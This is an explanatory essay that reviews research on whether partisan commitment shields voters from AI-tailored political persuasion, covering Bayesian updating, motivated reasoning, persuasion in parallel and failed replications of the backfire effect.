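# Does partisan commitment protect people from AI-tailored persuasion, or expose them to it?

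## What do partisan commitment, tailoring and persuasion mean here?

Political persuasion by artificial intelligence means using AI systems, chiefly chatbots, to change what people think of parties, candidates and policies, or what they do about them. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. These models can write an argument on almost any subject and answer objections to it in seconds. Campaigns have always tried to tailor their appeals to the audience, but a language model can tailor them to one person at a time, in conversation and at very little cost. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, but it is much less clear how it works on people who already support a party.

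Two voters prefer the same candidate. One has voted for the candidate's party all her life, calls it "my party" and has no doubts about the candidate. The other is unsure of his choice and has noticed a few things he dislikes about the candidate. Both read the same AI-written case against the candidate.

"Commitment" covers several things that can affect persuasion in different directions, so there are reasonable arguments both that loyal voters move less than leaners and that they move more. A loyal voter might move less because she is surer of her view and may not believe any of an attack on her own side. She might move more because she starts further from the message's conclusion, and so has further to move if she accepts any of it. She may also never have heard the bad news about her side presented well, while the leaner has already taken some of it into account.

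### The four parts of commitment

Distance is the gap between a person's prior attitude, meaning their view before the message arrives, and the position the message supports. Researchers usually measure the prior attitude by asking for a rating from 0 to 100, and can then choose which direction to push. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who began below 40 talked to a model that tried to raise their belief, and people who began above 60 talked to one that tried to lower it. Those in between were randomly assigned a direction. Nearly everyone with a clear view therefore faced an opposing message, and those with the most extreme views had the most room to move toward it.

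Attitude strength is different from distance. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) describes a strong attitude as one that lasts and affects what its holder thinks and does. A voter can be fully convinced of a lukewarm opinion of a candidate, or hold a very favorable opinion that a week of bad news would change. Researchers ask about strength directly. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) had Americans name a political issue they cared about deeply, then asked how certain they were of their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked believers in conspiracy theories how important the theory was to their view of the world, on a scale from 0 to 8. Certainty and importance often go together, but a person can be certain of something that matters little to her.

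Even certainty may not always protect people from persuasion. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) compared one-sided attitudes with mixed ones in three experiments, and proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. If so, certainty might protect a loyal voter who sees nothing wrong with her candidate, but not one who is certain despite misgivings.

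Party identity means thinking of oneself as a member of a party, as distinct from agreeing with its policies. Bankert and Huddy (2019), in *Partisan Identity Scale (PIS)*, measure it with eight questions, none of them about policy. The questions include how often a person says "we" when speaking of the party, feels criticism of it as a personal insult, or finds a day ruined by its poor showing in the polls. The four answers run from "never/rarely" to "always", and the score is the average. The scale captures differences among partisans that the usual single question about partisan strength misses. Among Dutch partisans, the probability of voting for one's own party rose from roughly 0.45 at the bottom of the identity scale to 0.90 at the top, but only from 0.40 to 0.75 across the range of the usual question.

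According to Bankert and Huddy, this kind of partisan identity stays stable as leaders and platforms change. A chatbot could therefore convince a loyal voter that her candidate's tax plan is bad without changing her vote. Hostility to the other party is separate from attachment to one's own. Bankert and Zingher (2026) cite earlier work by Bankert in which many partisans were deeply attached to their own party but did not dislike its rival as strongly.

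The last part is trust in sources. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, divide a source's credibility into trustworthiness and expertise, and stress that both depend on how the audience sees the source. Measures of trust in AI are still rather crude. Costello and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) asked about trust in AI to complete important tasks and, after the conversation, how biased people thought such models were. The question about bias probably comes closer to what matters in politics, because plenty of people would trust a chatbot with a spreadsheet but not on political questions.

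Among real voters, these traits tend to occur together, so comparing "strong" with "weak" partisans means comparing people who differ in several of them at once. Some of those differences should make people's views shift more, and others less. It helps to measure each trait separately before the message, as the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did with party identification, ideology, feelings about the two parties and trust in AI.

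### Measuring what a message did

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference in attitude between people who received it and comparable people who did not. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

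Comparing people's beliefs before and after a conversation can overstate its effect, because some of the change might have happened anyway. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a drop of 14.6 points. Belief also fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The estimated effect is therefore about 13 points. The same calculation applies to studies of persuasion about candidates.

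That small drop in the control group most likely reflects regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from day to day, and someone who gives a very high one is more likely to be on a high day than a low day, so her next rating tends to be lower whatever happens in between. Costello and colleagues made such a drop more likely by keeping only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. The drop can be larger over longer periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the ratings of control participants who began high had fallen by a later follow-up, although no chatbot had tried to persuade them. Researchers identify committed people by their extreme scores, so without a control group they would mistake some of this drop for persuasion.

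An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. A mean shift of 8 points could come from everybody moving 8, or from a fifth of the group moving 40 while the rest didn't move. Costello and colleagues also counted the people who changed sides. Among those who had leaned towards "true", 23.1% leaned towards "false" after the AI's arguments, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

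Researchers can randomly assign the messages people see, but not their party loyalty. An experiment might show that a message moved loyal voters by 5 points and unsure voters by 10. Even with a control group, that result would not by itself establish that loyalty caused the gap, because loyal voters may also be older, better informed or more suspicious of computers.

### The things that can happen

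Suppose a large group of loyal voters reads the case against their candidate, and a similar control group reads something irrelevant. No movement means that the two groups give the candidate the same average rating. Reduced movement means that the message lowers the loyal voters' average rating, but by less than it lowers the rating among unsure voters. This is a kind of resistance, but the message still worked. Backfire means that the loyal voters who read the message rate the candidate *higher* on average than the control group does. In everyday talk, "doubling down" can refer to either backfire or no movement, but the two require different evidence.

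The same voters might instead receive a congenial message, one that argues for what they already believe. It may move them further towards their own side, say from 80 to 86. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts this strengthening separately from a "flip", which is possible only for someone who began on the opposite side. A congenial message may also leave a voter's rating unchanged but lead her to do something she would not otherwise have done, such as donate or vote. This is mobilisation, and attitude questions can miss it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for real petitions in Britain. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots affected attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and actions mainly among people who already did.

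Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a ceiling effect explained that result in the petition experiments and found that it did not. A ceiling effect is a failure to detect change because people are already at the end of the scale. For example, a supporter who gives a petition the maximum rating cannot rate it higher afterwards, however moved she is. The problem can be severe in other studies. In Velez and Liu's first experiment, average certainty before any argument was 97 out of 100, and 71% of participants had chosen the maximum, so almost nobody had room to become more certain. A ceiling like that hides backfire but not persuasion, so it can make committed people look more open to argument than they are. To address this, Velez and Liu's later experiments used new measures of how extreme an attitude is and how far people will go to defend it.

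### How much should a fair-minded person move?

We can call a voter stubborn or gullible only if we have some idea of how much a reasonable person would have changed their mind. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that gives the right way to revise a belief given new evidence. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, apply it to voters as follows.

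The voter has a best guess about something, such as how honest a politician is. Call it μ. Her uncertainty about the guess is a standard deviation, σ₀: the smaller it is, the surer she is. The message points to a value x, and it has a standard deviation of its own, σ₁, which is small for a thorough investigation and large for a rumour. Both follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. The precision of each is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, and the new best guess is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

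new guess = (μ/σ₀² + x/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

A little algebra turns this into a form that is easier to read:

new guess = μ + (x − μ) × σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²)

The voter moves her guess part of the way toward the message. The size of the move is the gap between the two multiplied by a fraction, which depends on how sure she is of her guess compared with how reliable she thinks the message is.

A voter at 80 with a standard deviation of 10 receives a message that points to 40 with a standard deviation of 20. She moves 100/(100 + 400), or one fifth, of the 40-point gap. That is 8 points, so she ends at 72. A less certain voter, also at 80 but with a standard deviation of 20, moves half the way and ends at 60. The table adds further cases, all with a message that points to 40.

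| Voter | Start | Voter's standard deviation | Message's standard deviation | Fraction travelled | End | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 72 | 8 |
| Unsure | 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 60 | 20 |
| Certain, but closer to the message | 60 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 56 | 4 |
| Certain, and doubtful of the source | 80 | 10 | 40 | 6% | 77.6 | 2.4 |
| Certain and far away | 90 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 80 | 10 |
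| Unsure and close | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50 | 10 |

In the table, certainty reduces movement and distance increases it, even though nobody is biased. The last two rows are roughly the two voters from the beginning. The loyal voter has further to go than the leaner but covers a smaller share of the distance, and with these numbers they move by the same amount. With slightly different numbers, either could move more. So whether commitment protects people has no general answer, even for ideal reasoners, unless we specify which part of commitment we mean.

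The formula also has no term for party. Party loyalty can affect the result without bias, through a person's starting belief, their certainty about it or their trust in the source. Gerber and Green see bias only when the same information affects two people differently even though they were equally uncertain beforehand and found the source equally credible. Bullock argues in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal* that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, since even perfect Bayesians may not come to agree as they learn. Whether real partisans are biased in this sense is an empirical question. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill reports that they update by about 73% of the Bayesian amount, with a modest bias.

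The model should be applied to candidates with caution, because it concerns beliefs about facts, and a rating of a candidate mixes beliefs with preferences. Two voters can agree on what a privatisation plan would do and still judge it differently, because one cares about equality and the other about efficiency. Backfire also cannot occur in this simple version, because the new guess always lies between the old guess and the message. Druckman and McGrath note that more elaborate Bayesian models allow backfire when people draw different conclusions from the same message.

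### How an AI system tailors a message

Tailoring means fitting a message to facts about the recipient. The most direct source of these facts is the recipient's own account. Costello and colleagues asked participants why they found their theory convincing and what evidence they had, and the AI then responded to those reasons. The facts can also come from a profile. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models on conversations that came with nine facts about each participant, including age, gender, ideology and party. They also built a second model that predicted which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, and one version of it used the personal data to choose.

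Commercial chatbots can tailor their messages to users without a questionnaire, because they store notes on them from one conversation to the next. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, collected 12,112 of these notes from 766 people and sorted them by the kinds of personal data they held, including political views. A note can suggest a user's politics without mentioning them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tests AI agents with notes that the user is a Republican or a Democrat, and with notes that the user is a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that lean heavily towards one party in the United States.

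A chatbot can also tailor its messages without any stored information, by using each answer the loyal voter gives to choose which objection to address next. *AI Pandering* (2026) raises the concern that chatbots fit their information to a user's beliefs in this way. In the formula, a well-fitted reply is one that this reader sees as better evidence. Researchers disagree about how much tailoring adds, partly because "personalisation" has more than one meaning. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because one experiment fits messages to people's initial preferences and another to their demographic data.

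## Do partisans weigh unwelcome evidence unfairly?

Even a fair-minded voter gives little weight to a source she distrusts. But if she distrusts it only because she dislikes its conclusion, she is engaging in motivated reasoning: evaluating evidence to reach the conclusion she wants instead of an accurate one. Many researchers have assumed that party loyalty leads people to reason this way, but the experiments usually cited as evidence are harder to interpret than they seem.

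### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people more reason to avoid mistakes, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their judgments to others. These people generally thought harder and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning worked only if it came before they saw the information, so it seems to have changed how they took the information in.

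In Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal still reasons, but she searches her memory for facts and rules that support the answer she wants. She doesn't notice that she would have found different facts if she had wanted a different answer, so her conclusion feels objective to her. She also needs a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and when she can't construct one, she accepts the unwelcome conclusion. Kunda's theory therefore implies that strong evidence against a loyal voter's candidate should move her, though less than it would move someone with nothing at stake.

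One of Kunda's own experiments shows what good evidence for this looks like. She gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Different prior beliefs about caffeine are unlikely to explain this, because heavy and light consumers did not differ among the men, who presumably held the same range of beliefs. The women differed only when the article described the danger as serious, so only people for whom the article was bad news resisted it. A comparable test is hard to run in politics, because partisans nearly always already believe what they want to be true.

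In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) theorize that most political names and ideas carry a feeling that comes to mind before any facts do. A voter who hears the name Hillary Clinton, for example, likes or dislikes her a moment before remembering what offices she has held. That feeling then influences what information the voter looks for and how she judges it. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair but often fail.

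Taber and Lodge looked for two main signs that people weigh unwelcome evidence unfairly. The first is that people rate arguments for their own side as stronger than opposing ones. The second is that they spend more time and effort finding fault with opposing arguments, while accepting those for their own side largely at face value. Taber and Lodge expected both signs to be clearest among people who feel strongly about an issue and know a lot about politics, because these people have both the motive to reject opposing arguments and the knowledge to counter them.

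### The death penalty and gun control experiments

The best-known evidence comes from an older study, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which selected 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's results first, then its methods, along with criticisms and replies. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points, while opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8 points. After reading the same evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it, so the evidence appeared to increase their disagreement.

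The weakness in this result is that the researchers asked students how much their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring them before and after. Someone who has just enjoyed picking a study apart may well feel that her view has hardened, even if she would give the same rating as before. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller, McHoskey and colleagues again found that people judged essays on controversial issues in line with their prior attitudes, and that they polarised when asked to report their own change. Attempts to find polarisation by comparing ratings before and after mostly failed, as Taber and Lodge acknowledge. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people sometimes move from a moderate to an extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

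Taber and Lodge tried to improve on earlier experiments. In two studies with 262 students in all, they used six questions to measure attitudes before and after each student read four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. They took the arguments from real campaigners such as the National Rifle Association because they suspected that earlier experiments had used material too dull to provoke an emotional reaction. They repeatedly instructed students to put their feelings aside.

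Students with strong attitudes still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Students with weak attitudes hardly did so on affirmative action, but on gun control the difference between strong and weak attitudes was not statistically reliable. A hidden timer showed that students spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments on average, but those who felt strongly or knew a lot spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25% to 50%. In the second study, students also wrote down their thoughts. They wrote far more about opposing arguments, and almost all of it was critical. When students could choose which arguments to read, with each labelled by source, the most knowledgeable chose their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

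After rating the arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students also held more extreme views, about 27% further from the midpoint than before. This measure avoids the problem of self-reports, but the study had no control group, and thinking about an issue for half an hour might harden some opinions by itself. The groups compared were also small, with about 40 students each.

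### Why a fair reader can look biased

Taber and Lodge were unsure whether to call this irrational. They had some sympathy with the view that they should have written "skepticism" instead of "bias", because a person who has thought hard about an issue has reason to trust her own conclusion over the latest campaign literature.

A calculation shows how much that defence can justify. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She knows that half the studies on the subject are sound and half are worthless, but she can't tell which are which from their methods. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and worthless ones 50% of the time. She now reads a study that finds no deterrence.

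Given her 90% confidence that deterrence is real, the chance that the study is sound is 26%. A sound study would produce this finding 18% of the time. That is the sum of 0.9 × 0.1, for the case where deterrence is real and the study errs, and 0.1 × 0.9, for the case where it isn't real and the study is correct. A worthless study would produce the finding 50% of the time. Sound and worthless studies are equally common, so the chance that this one is sound is 18/(18 + 50). The table gives the result for both possible findings, and for a sceptic who starts out 10% confident that deterrence is real.

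| Reader | Study's finding | Chance that the study is sound | Belief in deterrence before | Belief in deterrence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | Deterrence | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Believer | No deterrence | 26% | 90% | 79% |
| Sceptic | Deterrence | 26% | 10% | 21% |
| Sceptic | No deterrence | 62% | 10% | 5% |

Each reader thinks the study that supports their view is more than twice as likely to be sound as the other, although the methods are identical. The Stanford ratings have the same pattern, but both readers here want only the truth, so ratings of arguments can't establish bias by themselves. The last two columns show that both readers also shift their views towards whichever study they read, including the one they think is probably worthless.

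Differences in trust can have a similar effect. Druckman and McGrath describe a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report but believes an article about a climate hoax. She may be protecting her opinion, or she may honestly distrust climate scientists and trust the outlet that ran the article. Her behaviour would look the same either way. Both explanations also fit an experiment they describe, in which a statement about the scientific consensus persuaded everyone except well-informed Republicans. A source she respects might persuade the sceptic if distrust is the reason, but it won't help much if she is protecting her opinion.

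Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that random assignment in the two standard experiments doesn't isolate the effect of political motivation. In the first, researchers describe the same study to everyone but randomly vary its conclusion, so that it suits some readers' politics and not others'. In the second, they hold the information fixed and randomly vary which party endorses it. Both designs are meant to vary only the political motive. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits with what readers already believe, and changing the endorser also changes how credible they find the endorsement. The experiments can therefore show that the change had an effect, but not that the wish for a congenial answer caused it.

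Even polarisation may not show that partisans weigh evidence unfairly. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that unbiased people can also move apart after reading the same mixed evidence, as the Stanford students said they had.

### Changing the order of the evidence

A better test needs some behaviour that a fair reasoner would never show, whatever her prior attitude and whomever she trusts. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found one in the order of information. Suppose a voter learns two things about a ballot measure: which party's politicians support it, and one reason for or against it. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the measure is good divided by the probability that it is bad. On a logarithmic scale, each piece of information simply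 adds or subtracts an amount:

log odds after = log odds before + amount for the endorsement + amount for the reason

A sum is the same in any order, so a fair reasoner ends up in the same place whichever she learns first. This holds even if she puts enormous trust in her party, because that trust only makes one of the amounts larger. (Little and Nunnari show that it also holds when the endorsement changes how she should interpret the reason.)

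For a motivated reasoner, by contrast, her party's endorsement of the measure should have a bigger effect when it comes before a criticism than when it comes after. If she already knows that her party backs the measure, she may skim past the criticism, whereas if she reads the criticism first, she takes it in before she knows that it is unwelcome.

In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans evaluated six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal in Colorado to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. They also randomised whether people saw a reason for or against the measure, and whether the reason or the endorsements came first.

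The familiar signs of bias all appeared. People rated a reason about 10 points higher out of 100 when it agreed with their prior attitude. An endorsement by their own party's politicians, compared with one from the other party, raised their stated chance of voting for the measure by about 12 points. Seeing a favourable reason, compared with an unfavourable one, raised it by only 5.5 points. But whether the endorsement came first made no detectable difference. Its effect was 0.8 points smaller when it did, and the data are consistent with an effect of at most about one point in the predicted direction. People did not remember unwelcome reasons less well, either.

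The second experiment left out the parties. Another 1,500 partisans each wrote a case for or against three of these measures, on a randomly assigned side, with a bonus if their case proved more persuasive than someone else's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and others only afterwards. This time the order mattered. Being assigned to argue in favour instead of against raised support by 7.1 points among those who learned their side late, and by 11.8 among those who learned it early. As those who knew their side in advance read the information, their views also moved towards that side, which accounts for roughly half of the extra effect.

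Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing does more than partisanship to make people reason unfairly. In neither experiment did the signs of unfairness vary much with how strongly people were attached to their party. These are among the cleanest results available, but they come from measures that few people had strong feelings about. On abortion or immigration, voters already know where the parties stand, so researchers can't control when they find out. The test also can't detect a wish that shaped a person's prior attitude years ago but doesn't affect how she handles new evidence. Real partisans also often argue, so a loyal voter who sets out to defend her candidate against a chatbot may be more like the people in the second experiment than those in the first.

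### Opposed groups that move the same way

The political scientist Alexander Coppock asks less about how people judge evidence and more about what they believe after seeing it. In 2014, he and a colleague repeated the death penalty experiment online. One group of 118 people read the same mixed evidence as the Stanford students. Under the original analysis, supporters and opponents again rated the studies in line with their views and reported moving apart. But the new experiment also randomly assigned other people to see different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Comparing those groups, Coppock found that both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had received. This held whether he used self-reports or ratings taken before and after.

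He calls this persuasion in parallel. Groups that disagree shift in the same direction by similar amounts, so they still disagree about as much as before. The 1979 data show traces of it. The table shows how much people said their belief in deterrence had changed after they saw a study's results but before they read about its methods or any criticisms.

| Group | After a study finding deterrence | After a study finding none | Difference between the two |
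|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters | +1.9 | −0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1979, opponents | +0.7 | −1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2014, supporters | +3.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| 2014, opponents | +0.2 | −3.4 | 3.6 |

These are self-reports, so the individual figures aren't very reliable. The last column is more informative, because a general tendency to report moving towards one's own side would affect both studies and largely cancel out. It shows that the content of the study mattered about as much to one camp as to the other. The 1979 students did report moving towards their own side whatever the study found, but only after the researchers had given them criticisms. As Kunda points out, the experiment therefore couldn't show whether people would have thought of such criticisms on their own.

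Reading about deterrence is a fairly mild test of party loyalty. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran a harder one in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, which pitted arguments against the position of the recipient's own party leader. Rand and Tappin describe the design in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all either Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each gave an opinion on five of 24 policy issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For instance, some Republicans read that a Senate report had found waterboarding to be of little use in getting reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed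 such techniques.

The argument worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed with it as on people who didn't, whereas it should have worked less well if loyalty shuts down reasoning. The leader's position did sway people, often by more than the argument did, but the two effects added together. This held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly later reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they survived additional checks.

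This kind of adding up can easily look like stubbornness. Suppose an argument lowers a Republican's support for a policy by 4 points, and news of Trump's endorsement raises it by 6. If she receives both, her support rises by 2 points, and an onlooker would probably conclude that the argument had failed or even backfired. But without the argument, her support would have risen by 6 points. In ordinary politics, loyal voters usually hear their leader's view along with the argument. They often also hear friendly media defend that view, which the experiment did not include. An argument could therefore persuade people without its effect showing up in the polls.

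The findings are also limited because the messages attacked policy positions, and a voter can give up a position on tariffs more easily than her candidate or party. Rand and Tappin also describe the changes as small. If most people move only slightly, loyal voters have little room to move less, so modest extra resistance would be hard to detect.

On this evidence, commitment strongly affects how people judge an opposing message but has less effect on how far they change their views. Committed people find such messages weaker, take longer over them and think of more objections, but a fair-minded person with firm views would do most of this too. These judgments are also a poor guide to persuasion. Coppock's participants rated the unwelcome study lower, yet supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Where commitment does keep people from changing their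 minds, firm prior attitudes and the influence of their own leaders can explain much of the resistance without unfair reasoning. The best evidence of unfairness comes from people who have a case to argue. Outside the laboratory, loyal voters can also avoid the opposing message altogether. Taber and Lodge's best-informed students partly did this, picking six arguments from their own side for every two from the other.

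## Can an opposing argument push committed people further away?

The most pessimistic prediction about loyal voters who do hear out the other side is backfire, where the message strengthens the view it argues against. If backfire were common, correcting a loyal voter's mistakes would be worse than leaving her alone, and a chatbot that argued against her candidate would help that candidate. After 2010, news reports often presented backfire as a general fact about people, based on a few small experiments.

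### Iraq's weapons and Bush's tax cuts

The experiments come from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by describing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students' version also reported that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

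Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the press couldn't explain the conservatives' reaction, because someone who distrusts a correction should ignore it rather than become more convinced of the claim. They suggested that conservatives had argued against the correction in their heads, as Taber and Lodge's theory predicts, and ended up with more reasons for their belief than they started with.

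A second round in spring 2006, with 197 students, gave mixed results. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired among conservatives, 67% of whom agreed with the claim when they saw the correction, compared with 36% when they didn't. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and centrists but had no detectable effect on liberals, the group Nyhan and Reifler expected to hold that belief. A reworded version of the correction about Iraq's weapons now worked on conservatives.

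Nyhan and Reifler wondered whether the war had come to matter less to conservatives by 2006, so they looked separately at people who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Only eight of these people were right of centre. The correction had no statistically significant effect on conservatives in this group. The estimate fell just short of even a lenient threshold, but several later papers describe it as a backfire among the most committed.

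The two clear cases of backfire are based on 33 and 60 conservatives. In the first, the gap would have disappeared if a handful of students had answered differently. Nyhan, who coauthored the experiments, now thinks people have made too much of these results. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he counts backfire in two of the five experiments and calls it "extremely rare in practice".

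### Attempts to find it again

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues chosen because backfire seemed likely. Across five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they found no correction that triggered it. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that in an early version with 36 topics, one correction, about Iraq's weapons, did backfire. The effect disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply.

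These experiments tested factual beliefs, which a voter can revise without changing her opinion of a policy. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) also measured opinions. One of its three experiments was the repeat of the death penalty study. In another, people watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage and then named the hourly wage they wanted. The videos in favour raised that figure by about $1.50 among Democrats and 80 cents among Republicans, and the videos against lowered it by about $1.40 and $1.05. People who started with extreme positions also moved in the direction of the evidence.

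*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the failed replications and offers three possible explanations. Backfire may be hard to produce in whole groups, it may depend heavily on the particular claim, situation or person, or it may not exist.

The studies that reported backfire found it in a different subgroup almost every time: people worried about vaccine side effects, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and supporters of Sarah Palin who knew a lot about politics. If backfire depended on the person, the same kind of person should show it repeatedly. Chance can easily produce a pattern like this, because a researcher who checks ten unrelated subgroups, with a 2.5% risk of a false backfire in each, has a 22% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

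Poor measurement makes such accidents more likely. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of those that combined several questions. Single questions are more prone to regression to the mean. If someone's rating of a false claim is unusually low before a correction and returns to its usual level afterward, the rise looks like backfire.

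In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether corrections make people believe false claims more. In two experiments with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims, on topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite contains meat, and rated them again three weeks later. Only one group read corrections after the first rating. No claim backfired more often in that group than in the other. The claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently (the correlations were −0.61 and −0.73). How important a claim was, and how strongly people had believed it, made no detectable difference.

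Nyhan argues that false beliefs last for years, even if corrections usually work, because the effects of a correction fade while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level. Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

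### Did the researchers choose the wrong issues?

People who believe in backfire can reasonably object that it is supposed to protect beliefs that matter deeply to a person, whereas the researchers chose the issues themselves, often from the news. An American can have a strong opinion on the minimum wage without caring much who wins the argument.

In an experiment that Guess and Coppock ran days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, evidence for or against gun control had no detectable effect on the 1,274 people who called the issue important. The only hint of backfire came from 355 people who said the issue mattered little to them, and it disappeared once Guess and Coppock adjusted for the number of comparisons. But people can call an issue important without caring about it more than any other.

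Velez and Liu designed their experiments to address this reply. They asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and to state their position on it. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, condensed each answer into a one-sentence statement and wrote arguments about it. For example, a supporter of universal healthcare might read that it would mean long waits for non-urgent procedures. The answers covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of them.

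In the first experiment, 1,782 people read four short arguments against their position, four in favour, or two of each, and wrote their thoughts on each one. To encourage motivated reasoning, Velez and Liu told half the participants not to worry about accuracy and to consider what each argument meant to them given their beliefs. They told the other half to put their feelings aside and consider whether each argument was true.

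People criticised the arguments in 25% of their responses when all four opposed their position, compared with 9% when all four supported it. But their agreement with their own position, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed by less than 0.03 points between the groups. Certainty fell in one of the four comparisons, by 0.9 points out of 100, among people who saw mixed arguments and were told not to worry about accuracy. None of the comparisons showed a backfire effect, but average certainty started at 97 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, so a backfire effect could have gone undetected.

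The second experiment measured attitudes a week before presenting the arguments, so that participants would feel less pressure to repeat their earlier answers. To check that the attitudes were strong, it also asked about a second issue on which participants had no strong opinion. Average certainty was 96 for the issue they cared about and 65 for the other. After a week, 81% gave exactly the same level of agreement on the first issue, compared with 44% on the second. Opposing arguments still didn't harden views on average, and participants who had been told to be accurate became slightly less certain.

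The one-sentence arguments may have been too weak to provoke anybody. In a separate test, people rated GPT-3's opposing arguments as persuasive as ones written by humans, but GPT-3's were brief and calm. For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had the model write a passionate paragraph against each person's position, still without insults. A control group read an unrelated text. The paragraph reduced people's agreement with their original position by half a point on the seven-point scale. It worked better on people who knew more about politics, even though they should have been best at resisting it.

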